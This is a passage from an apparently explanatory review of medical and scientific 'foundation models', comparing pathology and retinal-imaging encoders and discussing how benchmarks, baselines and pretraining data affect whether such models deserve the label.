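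But DinoSSLPath is a poor example of a conventional network. Alfasly and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Mingu Kang and colleagues as its source. Ochi and colleagues cite the same paper in their list of pathology foundation models, where they call the model "Lunit" after the company that made it. They report that it was trained on 32.6 million tiles from about 37,000 slides, some of them from outside TCGA. Neidlinger, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025) also count DinoSSLPath as a foundation model in *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology*.

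DinoSSLPath arguably counts as a foundation model under the Stanford definition too, because it was trained with self-supervision on many kinds of tumour and has since been applied to dozens of tasks. That leaves KimiaNet as the only conventional network in the test. The results support the claim that pathology slides are better training data than web images more strongly than the claim that conventional networks outperform foundation models.

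### Model size in the Mount Sinai benchmark

A fairer test of size compares encoders that all learned from pathology slides. Campanella and colleagues, mostly at Mount Sinai in New York, reported such a comparison in a July 2024 preprint. They trained two encoders, with 22 million and 86 million parameters, and compared them with CTransPath, UNI, Virchow and Prov-GigaPath, as well as a network pretrained on ImageNet's everyday photographs.

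The benchmark has 20 tasks. Nine involve detecting a disease, such as breast cancer or inflammatory bowel disease. Ten involve predicting a biomarker, a molecular feature that helps doctors choose a treatment, and one involves predicting whether lung cancer will respond to immunotherapy. For each task, the researchers kept the encoder fixed and trained the same kind of aggregator on 80% of the slides, then tested it on the other 20%. They repeated this with 20 random splits.

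On disease detection, every encoder had an AUC above 0.9, including the one pretrained on photographs. The 22-million-parameter model performed comparably to Prov-GigaPath, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and Campanella and colleagues found no evidence that performance improved with size. CTransPath was consistently worse than the other pathology encoders. It has slightly more parameters than the smallest model, but it was trained with an older method on a much smaller dataset.

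The small models had an advantage because they were trained on 423,563 Mount Sinai slides, and all nine detection tasks also used Mount Sinai slides from the same type of scanner. The researchers made sure that no slide was in both sets, but the hospital was unfamiliar only to the larger models. The result shows that 22 million parameters are enough for these tasks when the training slides come from the same hospital. It is weaker evidence that such a small model would do as well on slides from elsewhere.

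Larger models tended to do better on biomarkers, although not on all of them. UNI, Virchow and Prov-GigaPath were better than the two small models at predicting HER2, a protein that guides breast cancer treatment. For the other breast biomarkers, size made little difference. UNI and Prov-GigaPath predicted lung cancer mutations better than Virchow and the two small models did.

Campanella and colleagues suspect that the lung results have more to do with training data than with model size. Prov-GigaPath was trained on about 77,000 lung slides and UNI on about 10,000, but the small models were trained on only about 1,000. Virchow's result fits this explanation better than one based on size, since Virchow did worse than UNI despite having twice as many parameters. It did worse even though most of the benchmark's lung slides came from Virchow's own hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering, and some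 may have been in its training data.

None of the encoders predicted the response to immunotherapy well. UNI did best, with an AUC of 0.6. Other researchers have reached about 0.7 with features that describe how neighbouring cells are arranged, so the slides seem to contain some of the relevant information.

The amount of hardware time used in training didn't predict the results either. UNI took 32 graphics cards 32 hours, or 1,024 card-hours. The smallest model took 12 cards 424 hours. Those cards had half as much memory, so Campanella and colleagues count each hour as half, which gives 2,544 card-hours. UNI used less than half as much hardware time but did better on biomarkers on average.

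Differences between the tasks may explain why these findings seem to conflict with the steady gains that Vorontsov and colleagues reported for cancer detection. The Mount Sinai benchmark used a separate detector for each disease, and most scores were already so high that a better encoder had little room to improve them. The Virchow test used one detector for 16 types of cancer, seven of them rare. A larger model may help more on a harder task, but the two studies also used different slides, so this is only a plausible explanation.

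### Amount and variety of slides

Neidlinger and colleagues compared 19 models on 31 tasks, using slides from 6,818 patients with lung, colorectal, stomach or breast cancer. They trained the aggregators on TCGA and tested them on patients from other collections that no model had used for pretraining. This avoids favoring models pretrained on data from the same source as the test slides, a problem that complicates the Mount Sinai results. The table gives the average AUC for some of the models, with parameter counts for the image encoder alone.

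| Model | Parameters | Pretraining data | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 86 million | 1.17 million images with captions | 0.71 |
| Virchow2 | 632 million | 3.1 million slides | 0.71 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 1.1 billion | 171,189 slides | 0.69 |
| DinoSSLPath | about 22 million | about 37,000 slides | 0.69 |
| UNI | 307 million | 100,426 slides | 0.68 |
| Virchow | 632 million | 1,488,550 slides | 0.67 |
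| CTransPath | 28 million | about 32,000 slides | 0.67 |
| Phikon | 86 million | 6,093 slides | 0.65 |
| PLIP | 86 million | 208,414 images with captions | 0.64 |

DinoSSLPath tied with a model about 50 times its size, and CTransPath tied with one more than 20 times its size. DinoSSLPath also beat PLIP, as it had in the Mayo test. But CONCH, which was trained on captioned images like PLIP, shared first place. CONCH's images came from teaching materials and papers, so the weak results of PLIP and the other models Alfasly tested may have had more to do with image quality than with captions. CONCH's image encoder was also trained first on about 16 million tiles.

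Neidlinger and colleagues then correlated the performance of the models trained only on images with three measures of their pretraining data (the number of slides, patients and tissue sites). They did this for three kinds of task (tissue structure, biomarkers and patient outcomes). The nine correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.74. Only two were statistically significant, both for tissue structure, at 0.73 with the number of patients and 0.74 with the number of tissue sites.

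The lack of significance is weak evidence that data size doesn't matter, because there were few models and all nine correlations were positive. With ten models, for example, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant. However, the researchers did not adjust for running nine tests. If the tests were independent and there were no real relationships, the chance of at least one false positive would be 37%.

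The paper's abstract suggests that diversity of data outweighs volume. The two significant correlations don't support that, because one is with the number of patients, which is a measure of volume, and the two are nearly equal (0.73 and 0.74). The researchers' better example is CONCH, which beat BiomedCLIP with less than a tenth as many captioned images, although this could reflect the quality of the data as much as its diversity. In the 2024 preprint of the study, Neidlinger and colleagues attribute Virchow2's strong results to its coverage of about 200 tissue types, compared with 20 to 30 for other models, and to a more even balance among those types.

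The paper's supplement makes it possible to check how balanced four of the datasets were. Neidlinger and colleagues report Simpson's diversity index, the chance that two randomly chosen items come from different categories. This equals 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …), so it converts directly into the effective number of categories from the discussion of training data:

| Model | Simpson's index | Effective number of tissue types |
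|---|---|---|
| UNI | 0.93 | about 14 |
| Virchow2 | 0.92 | about 12 |
| Virchow | 0.86 | about 7 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.69 | about 3 |

Prov-GigaPath's slides cover 31 tissue types and UNI's cover 20, but Prov-GigaPath's are less balanced because over 45% of them are lung. Prov-GigaPath still scored slightly higher than UNI. Panakeia, a pair of models each trained on a single type of cancer, tied with UNI at 0.68 across all 31 tasks, which included cancers that neither Panakeia model was trained on. Broad data may be less important for working across organs than the Stanford definition implies, perhaps because glands, immune cells and dying tissue look similar in many organs.

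In *Evaluating Vision and Pathology Foundation Models for Computational Pathology*, Gevaert, Bareja and colleagues (2025) looked at both kinds of size. They tested 31 models on 41 tasks and sorted the pathology models into groups. Encoders with more than 300 million parameters did better than those with 21 or 85 million on 19 tasks from TCGA. The differences were not significant on seven tasks from another public tumour collection and eight from smaller datasets.

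The advantage on TCGA is hard to interpret. Many models were trained on TCGA slides, which could inflate their scores. But several of these models were small, including Phikon, CTransPath and DinoSSLPath, so the overlap would have narrowed the larger models' lead. The other two groups each had fewer than half as many tasks, which makes a real difference harder to detect in them.

The amount of training data had a clearer effect, up to a point. Models trained on fewer than 100,000 slides did significantly worse than the rest on all three groups of tasks. Models trained on 100,000 to 1 million slides did not differ significantly from those trained on more than 1 million. UNI, trained on about 100,000 slides, did better on all three groups than Virchow, trained on 1.5 million. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that diversity matters more beyond a certain amount of data, but they did not hold the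 amount fixed to test this.

Unlike Neidlinger and colleagues, Gevaert and colleagues found that pathology models trained on images and text did significantly worse than those trained on images alone, and they name CONCH as one of the models that generally underperformed. Some of this disagreement may arise because Gevaert and colleagues averaged the tile embeddings, whereas Neidlinger and colleagues trained a transformer to combine them. A model's rank can therefore depend on the small network added to it as well as on its own embeddings.

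Virchow2 came first in Gevaert's study and shared first place in Neidlinger's. In *PathBench* (2025), which tests 19 models on 64 tasks with slides from ten hospitals, it leads alongside H-Optimus-1. Virchow2 has the same number of parameters as the original Virchow, so a larger network can't explain its better results. Its developers used twice as many slides, with several stains and magnifications, and changed the training method. Some models in *PathBench* with around a billion parameters, including Prov-GigaPath, did no better than smaller ones.

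### Models trained on fewer slides

Some newer models achieve good results with far fewer slides than Virchow's 1.5 million. Phikon-v2 was trained on 58,359 slides from more than 100 public collections and, according to Zhang and colleagues, was competitive with leading models trained on private archives. Its developers tested it on eight tasks. Its training set has fewer slides than UNI's but more than four times as many tiles, about 460 million, because the developers cut more tiles from each slide.

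H0-mini has 86 million parameters and was trained on 6,093 TCGA slides, the same number as the original Phikon. Zhang and colleagues report that its results on two public benchmarks were competitive and that it was more robust to changes of stain and scanner. But H0-mini was distilled from a larger model, so it also benefited indirectly from the slides used to train that model. Its results show that a good pathology encoder can be small, but not that 6,093 slides are enough to train one from scratch.

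One of the main reasons for wanting a foundation model in pathology is to make up for a shortage of labelled patients. Neidlinger and colleagues tested how well the models do this by training aggregators on 300, 150 and 75 patients. All the models got worse by similar amounts as the number of patients fell. Virchow2 led on the most tasks with 300 patients, but with 75, CONCH led on five tasks, and Virchow2 and PRISM on four each. Pretraining at larger scale gave no special protection against a shortage of labels.

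### Slides from other hospitals

Hospitals prepare tissue with different chemicals, cut sections of different thickness and use different scanners, so the same disease can look slightly different in each. Self-supervised training has no labels to separate these differences from biology, so the resulting embeddings may record both. If one hospital supplies most of the cancer slides for a study and another supplies most of the healthy ones, an aggregator could score well by recognizing the hospital, and then fail on slides from a third.

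*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) introduces PathoROB, a benchmark for this problem built from slides prepared at several medical centres. One of its measures, the robustness index, shows how far a model's embeddings reflect biology rather than the centre that made the slide. All 20 pathology models tested had weaknesses. Their robustness differed substantially, and the differences were related to both the scale of pretraining and the training method.

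Kömen and colleagues also found that less robust embeddings could lead to serious diagnostic errors, both in classification and in searches for similar cases. Adjusting the colours of the images and correcting the embeddings afterwards, without retraining the models, reduced the risk but did not remove it. Some of the researchers work at Aignostics, which develops pathology models, and so have a commercial interest in the subject.

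Vorontsov and colleagues had reported more encouraging results. Virchow did well on a public test with slides from an unfamiliar hospital, and its score on another test fell by only 0.005 when the researchers stopped standardizing the colours. But those tests measured overall accuracy, which can stay high even if the embeddings also identify the hospital. The problem may appear only when disease and hospital are correlated in the aggregator's training data.

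Neidlinger and colleagues found a more visible example when they mapped which parts of a slide most influenced the predictions. With UNI, Virchow and two other encoders, the aggregator sometimes focused on pen marks on the glass. In one hospital collection, 90% of the sampled slides had such marks. The marks were equally common in every diagnostic category, so they did not distort the overall scores, but with Virchow, the focus on them coincided with mistakes in predicting which side of the colon a tumour came from.

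## Retinal imaging: the same label on models of very different size

Retinal imaging allows a more direct comparison between a large foundation model and a small one than pathology does. RETFound, from 2023, has about 300 million parameters. RETFound-Green, from 2025, has about 22 million and was trained on a twelfth as many retinal photographs, yet its developers report that it performed better in most of their tests. Both teams call their model a foundation model. If the smaller one is, then a foundation model doesn't need a large parameter count. A large dataset may still be necessary, because RETFound-Green depends on far more data than its own training set.

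### How RETFound learned from unlabelled images

Doctors mostly use two kinds of image of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. A colour photograph shows the retina from the front, and optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses light to produce a cross-section of its layers. *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images* (Zhou, Chia and colleagues, 2023) describes RETFound, a model built from 904,170 colour photographs and 736,442 OCT scans, all unlabelled.

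Together these make up the 1.6 million images that people usually quote. But RETFound is two models of the same design, each trained on one kind of image, so neither learned from all 1.6 million. The data are also less varied than you might expect from the total. About 90% of the photographs came from 37,401 patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, all of whom had diabetes, and each patient contributed almost 22 on average.

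RETFound's pretraining method, masked autoencoding, works like this for a colour photograph:

1. Software crops the photograph, scales it to 224 × 224 pixels and cuts it into 196 square patches.
2. It hides 147 of the patches, or 75%. For OCT scans the share is 85%.
3. A large network, the encoder, turns the 49 visible patches into lists of 1,024 numbers.
4. A smaller network, the decoder, takes these lists, with placeholders for the hidden patches, and predicts the missing pixels.
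5. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the average squared difference between the predicted pixels and the real ones.

To do this well, the networks have to learn what retinas look like, including where the optic nerve lies and how blood vessels branch. Zhou and colleagues found that RETFound could redraw the optic nerve and the large vessels from the visible quarter of a photograph. Training took two weeks on eight Nvidia A100 data-centre processors, far less computation than the thresholds European law uses to classify models. After training, the researchers discarded the decoder and kept the encoder.

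For each downstream task, RETFound's developers added a small classifier and fine-tuned the network on labelled images. Some tasks were to diagnose eye diseases, such as glaucoma and diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes). RETFound graded diabetic retinopathy on three sets of photographs with AUCs from 0.822 to 0.943. Another task was to predict whether patients with wet macular degeneration in one eye would develop it in the other within a year (AUC 0.862 from photographs). RETFound was also tested on predicting heart failure (AUC 0.794), stroke (0.754), heart attack (0.737) and Parkinson's disease (0.669) within three years.

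The researchers compared RETFound with three networks of the same design but different pretraining. One had learned from about 14 million labelled everyday pictures, another from 1.4 million unlabelled ones, and the third only from retinal images. RETFound did best on most tasks. Its training had started from the second network's parameters instead of random numbers, so its advantage over the third network came from everyday pictures.

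Zhou and colleagues define a foundation model as a "large AI model trained on a vast quantity of unlabelled data at scale" that people can adapt to many downstream tasks. They cite the Stanford report, whose definition requires neither a large model nor unlabelled data. RETFound meets their stricter definition, at least by the standards of medical imaging. It would be hard to call RETFound-Green "large" or its training data "vast".

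### DERETFound and RETFound-Green

DERETFound, which has the same design as RETFound, was the first attempt to use fewer photographs. Its developers used only 150,786 real photographs, but they also trained an image generator to produce more than a million synthetic ones. Generating those images took 113 of the project's 163 A100-days, so DERETFound used less patient data than RETFound but more computation.

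Engelmann and Bernabeu trained RETFound-Green for eight hours on one gaming graphics card, at an estimated cost of under $100, compared with about $10,000 for RETFound. Counting repeat uses of the same image, RETFound was trained on about 723 million images and RETFound-Green on 9 million. RETFound-Green's network is about a fourteenth the size of RETFound's.

| | RETFound | DERETFound | RETFound-Green |
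|---|---|---|---|
| Real colour photographs | 904,170 | 150,786 | 75,000 |
| Parameters | 303 million | about 303 million | about 22 million |
| File size | 1.12 GB | 1.12 GB | 0.09 GB |
| Image size in pixels | 224 × 224 | 224 × 224 | 392 × 392 |
| Training compute (A100-days) | 112 | 163 | about 0.27 |
| Statistically significant wins in classification tests | 7 | 11 | 36 |

RETFound-Green's training method, token reconstruction, uses two copies of DINOv2, a general-purpose image model from Meta. The first copy never changes. It receives a clean retinal photograph and produces a token, here a list of 384 numbers, for each patch. The second copy receives a damaged version of the same photograph, with random noise in the pixels and up to a third of the patches missing. Training adjusts the second copy to bring its tokens closer to those of the first. If the first copy's token for patch k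 is tₖ and the second copy's is sₖ, the loss is the average over all patches of

|sₖ − tₖ|²

Engelmann and Bernabeu think that predicting tokens suits the retina better than predicting pixels, because signs of disease can be tiny. For example, a hidden patch of 16 × 16 pixels might contain a one-pixel dark spot that could be anywhere. The guess with the lowest expected squared error is then the average of all 256 possibilities, which looks almost exactly like a patch with no spot. Knowing that there is a spot would reduce the network's error by only 0.4%, so training does little to teach the network about spots. A token could instead contain a number that is high whenever the patch has a spot, and averaging over the possible positions would preserve that number. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers present it as a conjecture.

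### What RETFound-Green inherited

The photograph counts exclude the images used to train each model before the retinal stage. *Beyond Natural-Image Foundation Models* (Budimir, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that RETFound and DERETFound started from networks trained on about 1.4 million everyday pictures, while RETFound-Green started from DINOv2 parameters trained on 142 million. With these included, RETFound-Green's training data contain about 60 times as many images as the data for RETFound's colour model. The compute figures also cover only the retinal stage.

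This inheritance matters especially for RETFound-Green because DINOv2 also supplies its training targets. A network that did the training task perfectly would nearly reproduce DINOv2's own output on clean photographs. The natural control is therefore DINOv2 with no retinal training. Engelmann and Bernabeu's main comparisons include only the three retinal models, so they can't show how much the 75,000 photographs added.

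RETFound-Green also uses about three times as many pixels per photograph as RETFound, which could help it detect small lesions. The higher resolution probably doesn't fully explain its performance, since a version trained at RETFound's lower resolution also did well.

The 36 wins are weaker evidence than they look. For each task, Engelmann and Bernabeu drew 100 random samples, with replacement, from one set of test photographs, scored the models on every sample, and ran a significance test on the 100 pairs of scores from the best two. But resampling the same photographs does not add patients. If one model's lead were only as large as its standard error, an ordinary test would give a p-value of about 0.32, which is not significant. That model would still be ahead in about 84 of the 100 samples, and the test on all 100 samples would give a p-value far below 0.0001. A "significant" win therefore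 shows which model scored higher on these photographs, but not that it would do so on new ones. Many of the tasks also use different labels for the same photographs, so the wins are not independent of one another.

The variety of the tests, which used six datasets from several countries, gives RETFound-Green better support. One dataset contained retinal images of premature babies, although all three models had learned only from images of adults. RETFound-Green also led when the researchers trained a classifier on patients from one country and tested it on patients from another.

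Most of these tests used linear probes, which may have put RETFound and DERETFound at a disadvantage. *Representation Transfer of Foundation Models for Ultra-Widefield Retinal Imaging* (Gong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three networks of equal size, trained on the same everyday pictures by different methods. With the networks frozen, the one trained by masked autoencoding was the worst at grading diabetic retinopathy. When the researchers also trained the last block of layers, that network's score rose by 0.29, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the doctors' grades and 0 is chance. The other two improved much less. Masked autoencoding may therefore produce useful features that a simple classifier can't easily use.

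Engelmann and Bernabeu's own results fit this explanation. On three datasets, they compared RETFound-Green under a linear probe with fully fine-tuned versions of RETFound that its developers had released. RETFound-Green had 11 significant wins and RETFound had 9, a much smaller lead than 36 to 7. The result is still impressive for RETFound-Green, because a linear probe for a yes-or-no question has only 385 adjustable numbers, whereas fine-tuning RETFound adjusts more than 303 million.

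Engelmann and Bernabeu accept that scale could still help. They suggest that a version of RETFound-Green trained with RETFound's resources might do even better, but explain that they could not afford to train one.

Whether RETFound-Green passes a test of data scale depends on whether the data it inherits from DINOv2 count. Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, suggest that a foundation model should have learned from roughly a million or more images, records or other units, though they call this "a guide, not a cut-off". RETFound-Green's own 75,000 photographs fall far short of that, but it passes easily if DINOv2's pictures are included. Kishore and Navaneethan also ask for adaptation to several tasks and for success on at least one task, site or population absent from pretraining. RETFound-Green meets both conditions.

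### Retinal models against general-purpose image models

If so much of a retinal model's ability comes from everyday pictures, retinal training may be unnecessary for some tasks. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is an Ultra Large Natural Image-Based Foundation Model Superior to a Retina-Specific Model?* by fine-tuning RETFound and three sizes of DINOv2 in the same way. Several of RETFound's developers worked on the study, so it is unlikely to be biased against RETFound.

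The largest DINOv2 model and RETFound each have about 303 million parameters. The DINOv2 model did better at detecting diabetic retinopathy on all three datasets, with AUCs of 0.952, 0.906 and 0.850 against RETFound's 0.944, 0.883 and 0.823. On one glaucoma dataset, even the 22-million-parameter DINOv2 beat RETFound, 0.958 to 0.940. But RETFound did better at predicting heart failure, heart attack and stroke. Because the two larger models are the same size, the differences between their results must come from their training data, their training methods or both.

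Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, found that much smaller networks could also compete. They fine-tuned RETFound and several networks pretrained on everyday pictures. The table gives the accuracy of the best RETFound version and of the best network with fewer than 30 million parameters.

| Task | Best small network | RETFound |
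|---|---|---|
| Sorting OCT scans into eight categories | 97.96% | 97.29% |
| Grading diabetic macular oedema (swelling of the central retina) | 99.24% | 99.06% |
| Detecting glaucoma | 93.19% | 92.57% |
| Grading diabetic retinopathy | 69.61% | 71.15% |

The differences are small, amounting to fewer than two images in every thousand for macular oedema. The researchers also measured each network's accuracy on the same images they used to choose its best round out of 100 rounds of training, which tends to inflate scores. The table is good evidence that small general-purpose networks come close to RETFound, but not that they beat it.

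Two of these tasks also had more than 100,000 labelled images each, and pretraining usually matters most when labels are scarce. Kishore and Navaneethan conclude from Isztl's study and *Are Traditional Deep Learning Model Approaches as Effective as a Retinal-Specific Foundation Model?* (2025) that RETFound's advantage over ordinary pretrained networks shrinks or disappears when labels are plentiful. But DINOv2 generally kept its lead over RETFound on eye diseases even when Hou and colleagues repeated their tests with as little as 10% of the labelled data.

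The cleanest test of retinal pretraining holds the network and its starting point fixed. Budimir and colleagues did this with DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, which learned from 1.7 billion everyday pictures. They compared it with a version that had gone on to learn from RETFound's 904,000 colour photographs. The task was to outline lesions, the optic disc and blood vessels, with both networks frozen. The Dice score measures how well a predicted outline matches an expert's:

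Dice = 2 × (area in both outlines) / (area of one + area of the other)

The extra retinal training lowered the average score from 45.7% to 42.4% for lesions and the optic disc, and from 60.6% to 54.6% for vessels. A third version of DINOv3, trained on 493 million satellite images and no medical ones, scored 48.0% for lesions and the optic disc and 60.5% for vessels. The researchers chose satellite images because rivers and roads branch and curve somewhat like blood vessels.

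The lesion dataset had only 81 photographs, and fine-tuning might have changed the models' ranking. Even so, training on 904,000 retinal images made the frozen features worse for these tasks, so a large specialist dataset does not guarantee a better base for specialist work.

### Whether one organ is enough

RETFound did best against DINOv2 on diseases outside the eye, and these results are the main reason to think that a model of one organ can have a wide range of tasks. Retinal images show small blood vessels and nerve tissue without surgery, and both can change with disease elsewhere in the body. Kishore and Navaneethan even describe a foundation model of the retina as, in effect, a model of what diabetes does to small blood vessels generally. Nobody chose RETFound's pretraining images for what they might reveal about heart failure or Parkinson's disease, so success at predicting either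 would be a good example of the unplanned usefulness that the name "foundation model" implies.

RETFound's predictions of heart failure, heart attack and stroke are weak. Zhou and colleagues tested it first on patients from Moorfields, the hospital that had supplied most of its pretraining images, and then on volunteers from UK Biobank, a national health study. For stroke, the AUC from colour photographs was 0.16 lower on the UK Biobank volunteers. In Hou's version of the UK Biobank test, RETFound scored 0.674 for heart failure, 0.594 for heart attack and 0.586 for stroke, where guessing would score 0.5. It still beat DINOv2, but both models predicted poorly. Kishore and Navaneethan judge such scores far too low for doctors to use. They also suspect that RETFound's pretraining data included UK Biobank images, but Zhou and colleagues list that collection only as test data.

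Age accounts for some of the performance, because older people have more heart attacks and their retinas look different. When the heart attack patients were on average 5.3 years older than the comparison group, a formula using only age reached an AUC of 0.63, better than two of the networks Zhou and colleagues tested. RETFound's performance stayed stable when they used comparison groups closer in age, so it had probably learned something about disease as well.

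The tasks in Zhou's tests are also alike in form, because RETFound always assigns an image to a category, either a disease the patient has now or one that may develop later. Jin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of vision and vision-language foundation models in ophthalmology*, consider transfer between tasks a defining feature of foundation models, and their examples include outlining structures and writing reports as well as diagnosis and prognosis. By that standard, RETFound's developers demonstrated only part of that range of tasks.

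Some researchers use the label even more loosely. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review, includes DRStageNet among its foundation models for the eye, though it notes that the model was tailored to one task, grading the severity of diabetic retinopathy. That does not seem to fit "a wide range of downstream tasks". RETFound is much broader. One of its test datasets covers 39 categories of eye disease and other conditions, and ophthalmologists can reuse the same encoder for all of them, so it is reasonable to call it a foundation model for ophthalmology. Its predictions about the heart and brain add less to that case than their novelty suggests, because doctors cannot yet rely on them.

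## How to test whether a model deserves the label

A hospital needs more than the label "foundation model for ophthalmology" to decide whether to use RETFound. People usually take "foundation model" to mean that one pretrained model will do well on many tasks with little additional training. Researchers can test each part of that claim.

### From the label to tests

To test whether a model adapts to new tasks with little extra training, researchers need to report results with frozen weights and results after fine-tuning separately, because the two can rank models differently. *NABench* (2025), a benchmark of models for DNA and RNA, found that GPT-like models did best without task-specific training, but many BERT-like models overtook them after training on labelled data.

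The fine-tuning method also matters. In *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*, Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned AIDO.Cell, a small model of gene activity, in two ways. One improved on the frozen embeddings, and the other made the predictions worse.

Measuring how many labelled examples a foundation model saves requires training sets of several sizes. If a rival model needs 1,000 labelled examples to reach the accuracy that the foundation model reaches with 100, pretraining has saved 900. A single comparison with plentiful labels can miss this saving. In *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026), supervised models identified the main cell types in the aortic wall almost perfectly, so that test could hardly separate good models from bad ones.

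A test of whether a model works in new places should use data from hospitals or instruments that supplied nothing to pretraining or adaptation. A random split of the images doesn't meet this requirement, because it puts images from every hospital in both the training and test sets.

Researchers also have to check whether the pretraining data included the test data. If a model's true accuracy is a, and it has memorized the answers to a fraction f of the questions, its measured accuracy is

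f + (1 − f) × a

If a is 80% and f is 10%, the score rises to 82%, and a two-point lead would be enough to decide many published comparisons. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of language models applied to tables, graphs and other structured data, cites strong results on tables that researchers could not distinguish from memorization. An image encoder trained on test images without their diagnoses can't have memorized the answers, but its embeddings may still fit those images unusually well.

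### What each comparison rules out

A score of 90% means little until readers know what else would have scored 90%. Four comparisons answer different questions:

| Compare the model with | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| A task-specific baseline, tuned with equal care | Does the user need a foundation model for this task? |
| The same network with random parameters | Did pretraining contribute anything? |
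| A general-purpose model from outside the field | Did the specialist data contribute anything? |
| The same network pretrained on the task's own data | Did the breadth of the data contribute anything? |

The earlier tests comparing RETFound with DINOv2 were of the third kind. *Improving Genomic Models via Task-Specific Self-Pretraining* (2025) explores the fourth approach for DNA.

A network with random parameters is a surprisingly strong baseline because it still turns each input into many different features, and a classifier trained on them can pick out the useful ones. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim (2026), in *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*, froze seven pretrained models and compared each with five randomly initialized copies of the same network on classifying series of measurements taken over time. Pretraining raised accuracy by 2.58 percentage points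 on average. It helped in 127 of 183 comparisons and hurt in 53.

Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim found a significant gain for only one model, NuTime, after correcting for having run seven tests. They caution that this doesn't show that the other models are equivalent to random ones, since each test covered only 26 or 27 datasets. Larger size didn't seem to increase the benefit of pretraining, which added 2.3 points to the small version of a model called MOMENT and 1.8 to the large version.

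Pretraining can pass this test more clearly. In *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026), pretraining raised an image network's accuracy from 87.8% to 90.5%. The study used a stricter control, because the researchers trained the randomly initialized networks on the task, and for longer than the pretrained ones.

### The supervised-baseline study

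Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) ran the most extensive test against tuned baselines in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*. They noticed that many papers compared a new foundation model only with other foundation models. In genomics, satellite images and time series, they tested how well a model could do if it learned only from the task's own data.

For genomics and satellite images, they wrote a program that starts from a standard convolutional network, which slides small filters across the input. For each layer, the program chooses how many positions a filter reads, k, and the spacing between them, r. The filter then spans

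1 + (k − 1) × r

positions. A filter that reads 7 positions spaced 8 apart spans 49 letters of DNA. The program then tunes the training settings, picks the best candidate on validation data and trains it. This never takes much more computation than fine-tuning a foundation model.

For forecasting, Xu and colleagues used linear autoregression, a method about a century old. It predicts the next value from a weighted sum of the previous p values:

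xₜ = c + a₁xₜ₋₁ + a₂xₜ₋₂ + … + aₚxₜ₋ₚ

By default, common software for tuning a related method, ARIMA, looks back at most about five steps. With hourly data, that doesn't reach the same hour of the previous day. Xu and colleagues allowed up to 512 steps, so their largest model has 513 parameters. They chose the number of steps, p, using a standard criterion that penalizes extra parameters. They used a statistical test to decide whether to model the values or the changes between them.

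| | Genomics | Satellite images | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 18 | 9 | 28 |
| Measure | average score (higher is better) | average score (higher is better) | average error (lower is better) |
| Common baseline | 0.694 | 73.97 | 0.896 |
| Tuned baseline | 0.761 | 77.85 | 0.551 |
| Best foundation model | 0.725 | 78.80 | 0.538 |

The conclusion depends on the baseline. All 11 pretrained models beat the ordinary network on satellite images, but only three beat the tuned one. In forecasting, all nine foundation models had a much lower error than the usual automated ARIMA, but only four had a lower error than tuned autoregression.

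The results don't fully support the paper's summary that simple models match or beat the latest foundation models in all three fields. In forecasting, the foundation model TTM had an average rank of 2.2, against 5.5 for tuned autoregression, though its average error was only about 2% lower. In genomics, the tuned networks' large lead in average score came mostly from one group of tasks, and their average rank of 3.69 was barely better than the best foundation model's 3.81.

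The satellite comparison may also be unfair to the foundation models. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned those models themselves, and their versions consistently scored below the published results on earlier benchmarks. But they describe their automated search as a lower bound on what a person designing a model for the task could achieve.

Defenders of foundation models often say that they help when labels are scarce. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20% of the training data. Two foundation models in genomics and one in each of the other fields beat the tuned baselines, so the defence has some support but is far from a general rule. Of the three genomics models, the weakest with the full data did best with less, which is another reason to report results at several amounts of training data.

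The study also included a general-purpose image model pretrained on everyday pictures. It averaged 76.69 on the satellite tasks, and a satellite model of the same size averaged 77.18, so specialist pretraining seems to have added little. Parameter count did not reliably predict performance. The foundation model with the best average score in genomics had 1.9 million parameters and beat one with 2.5 billion, and TTM had at most 5 million. For satellite images, though, larger versions consistently did better.

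Later work has mostly supported the genomics result. *Genomic Foundationless Models* tested seven models on 52 tasks and found that randomly initialized versions of the same networks were strong baselines. *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics* (2026) suggests that this is because surrounding DNA gives much less information about missing letters than the words in an English sentence give about a missing word. As a result, it argues, the models never learn to predict confidently, and separately trained models disagree.

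The satellite evidence is more favourable to foundation models. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that they match or beat supervised baselines at classifying images and outlining objects. They do much worse at detecting changes between images, which Xu and colleagues did not test. In time series, Rezaee cites a study that removed the language model from three well-known forecasting systems built around one. Without it, the systems did as well or better, and training and running times fell by up to a factor of a thousand.

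### Single-cell models and gene perturbations

Biologists can turn a gene up or down in a cell, which they call a perturbation, and measure how the activity of every other gene responds. The roughly 20,000 human genes form about 200 million possible pairs, far too many to test, so a model that could predict the results would be very useful. Several foundation models pretrained on the gene activity of millions of cells seemed suited to the task.

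Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five of these models and two other deep-learning models with very simple rules. One dataset covered 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The researchers trained the models on all the single genes and half the pairs, then tested them on the other half, with five random splits. For genes A and B, the additive baseline predicts

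ŷ = y(A) + y(B) − y(control)

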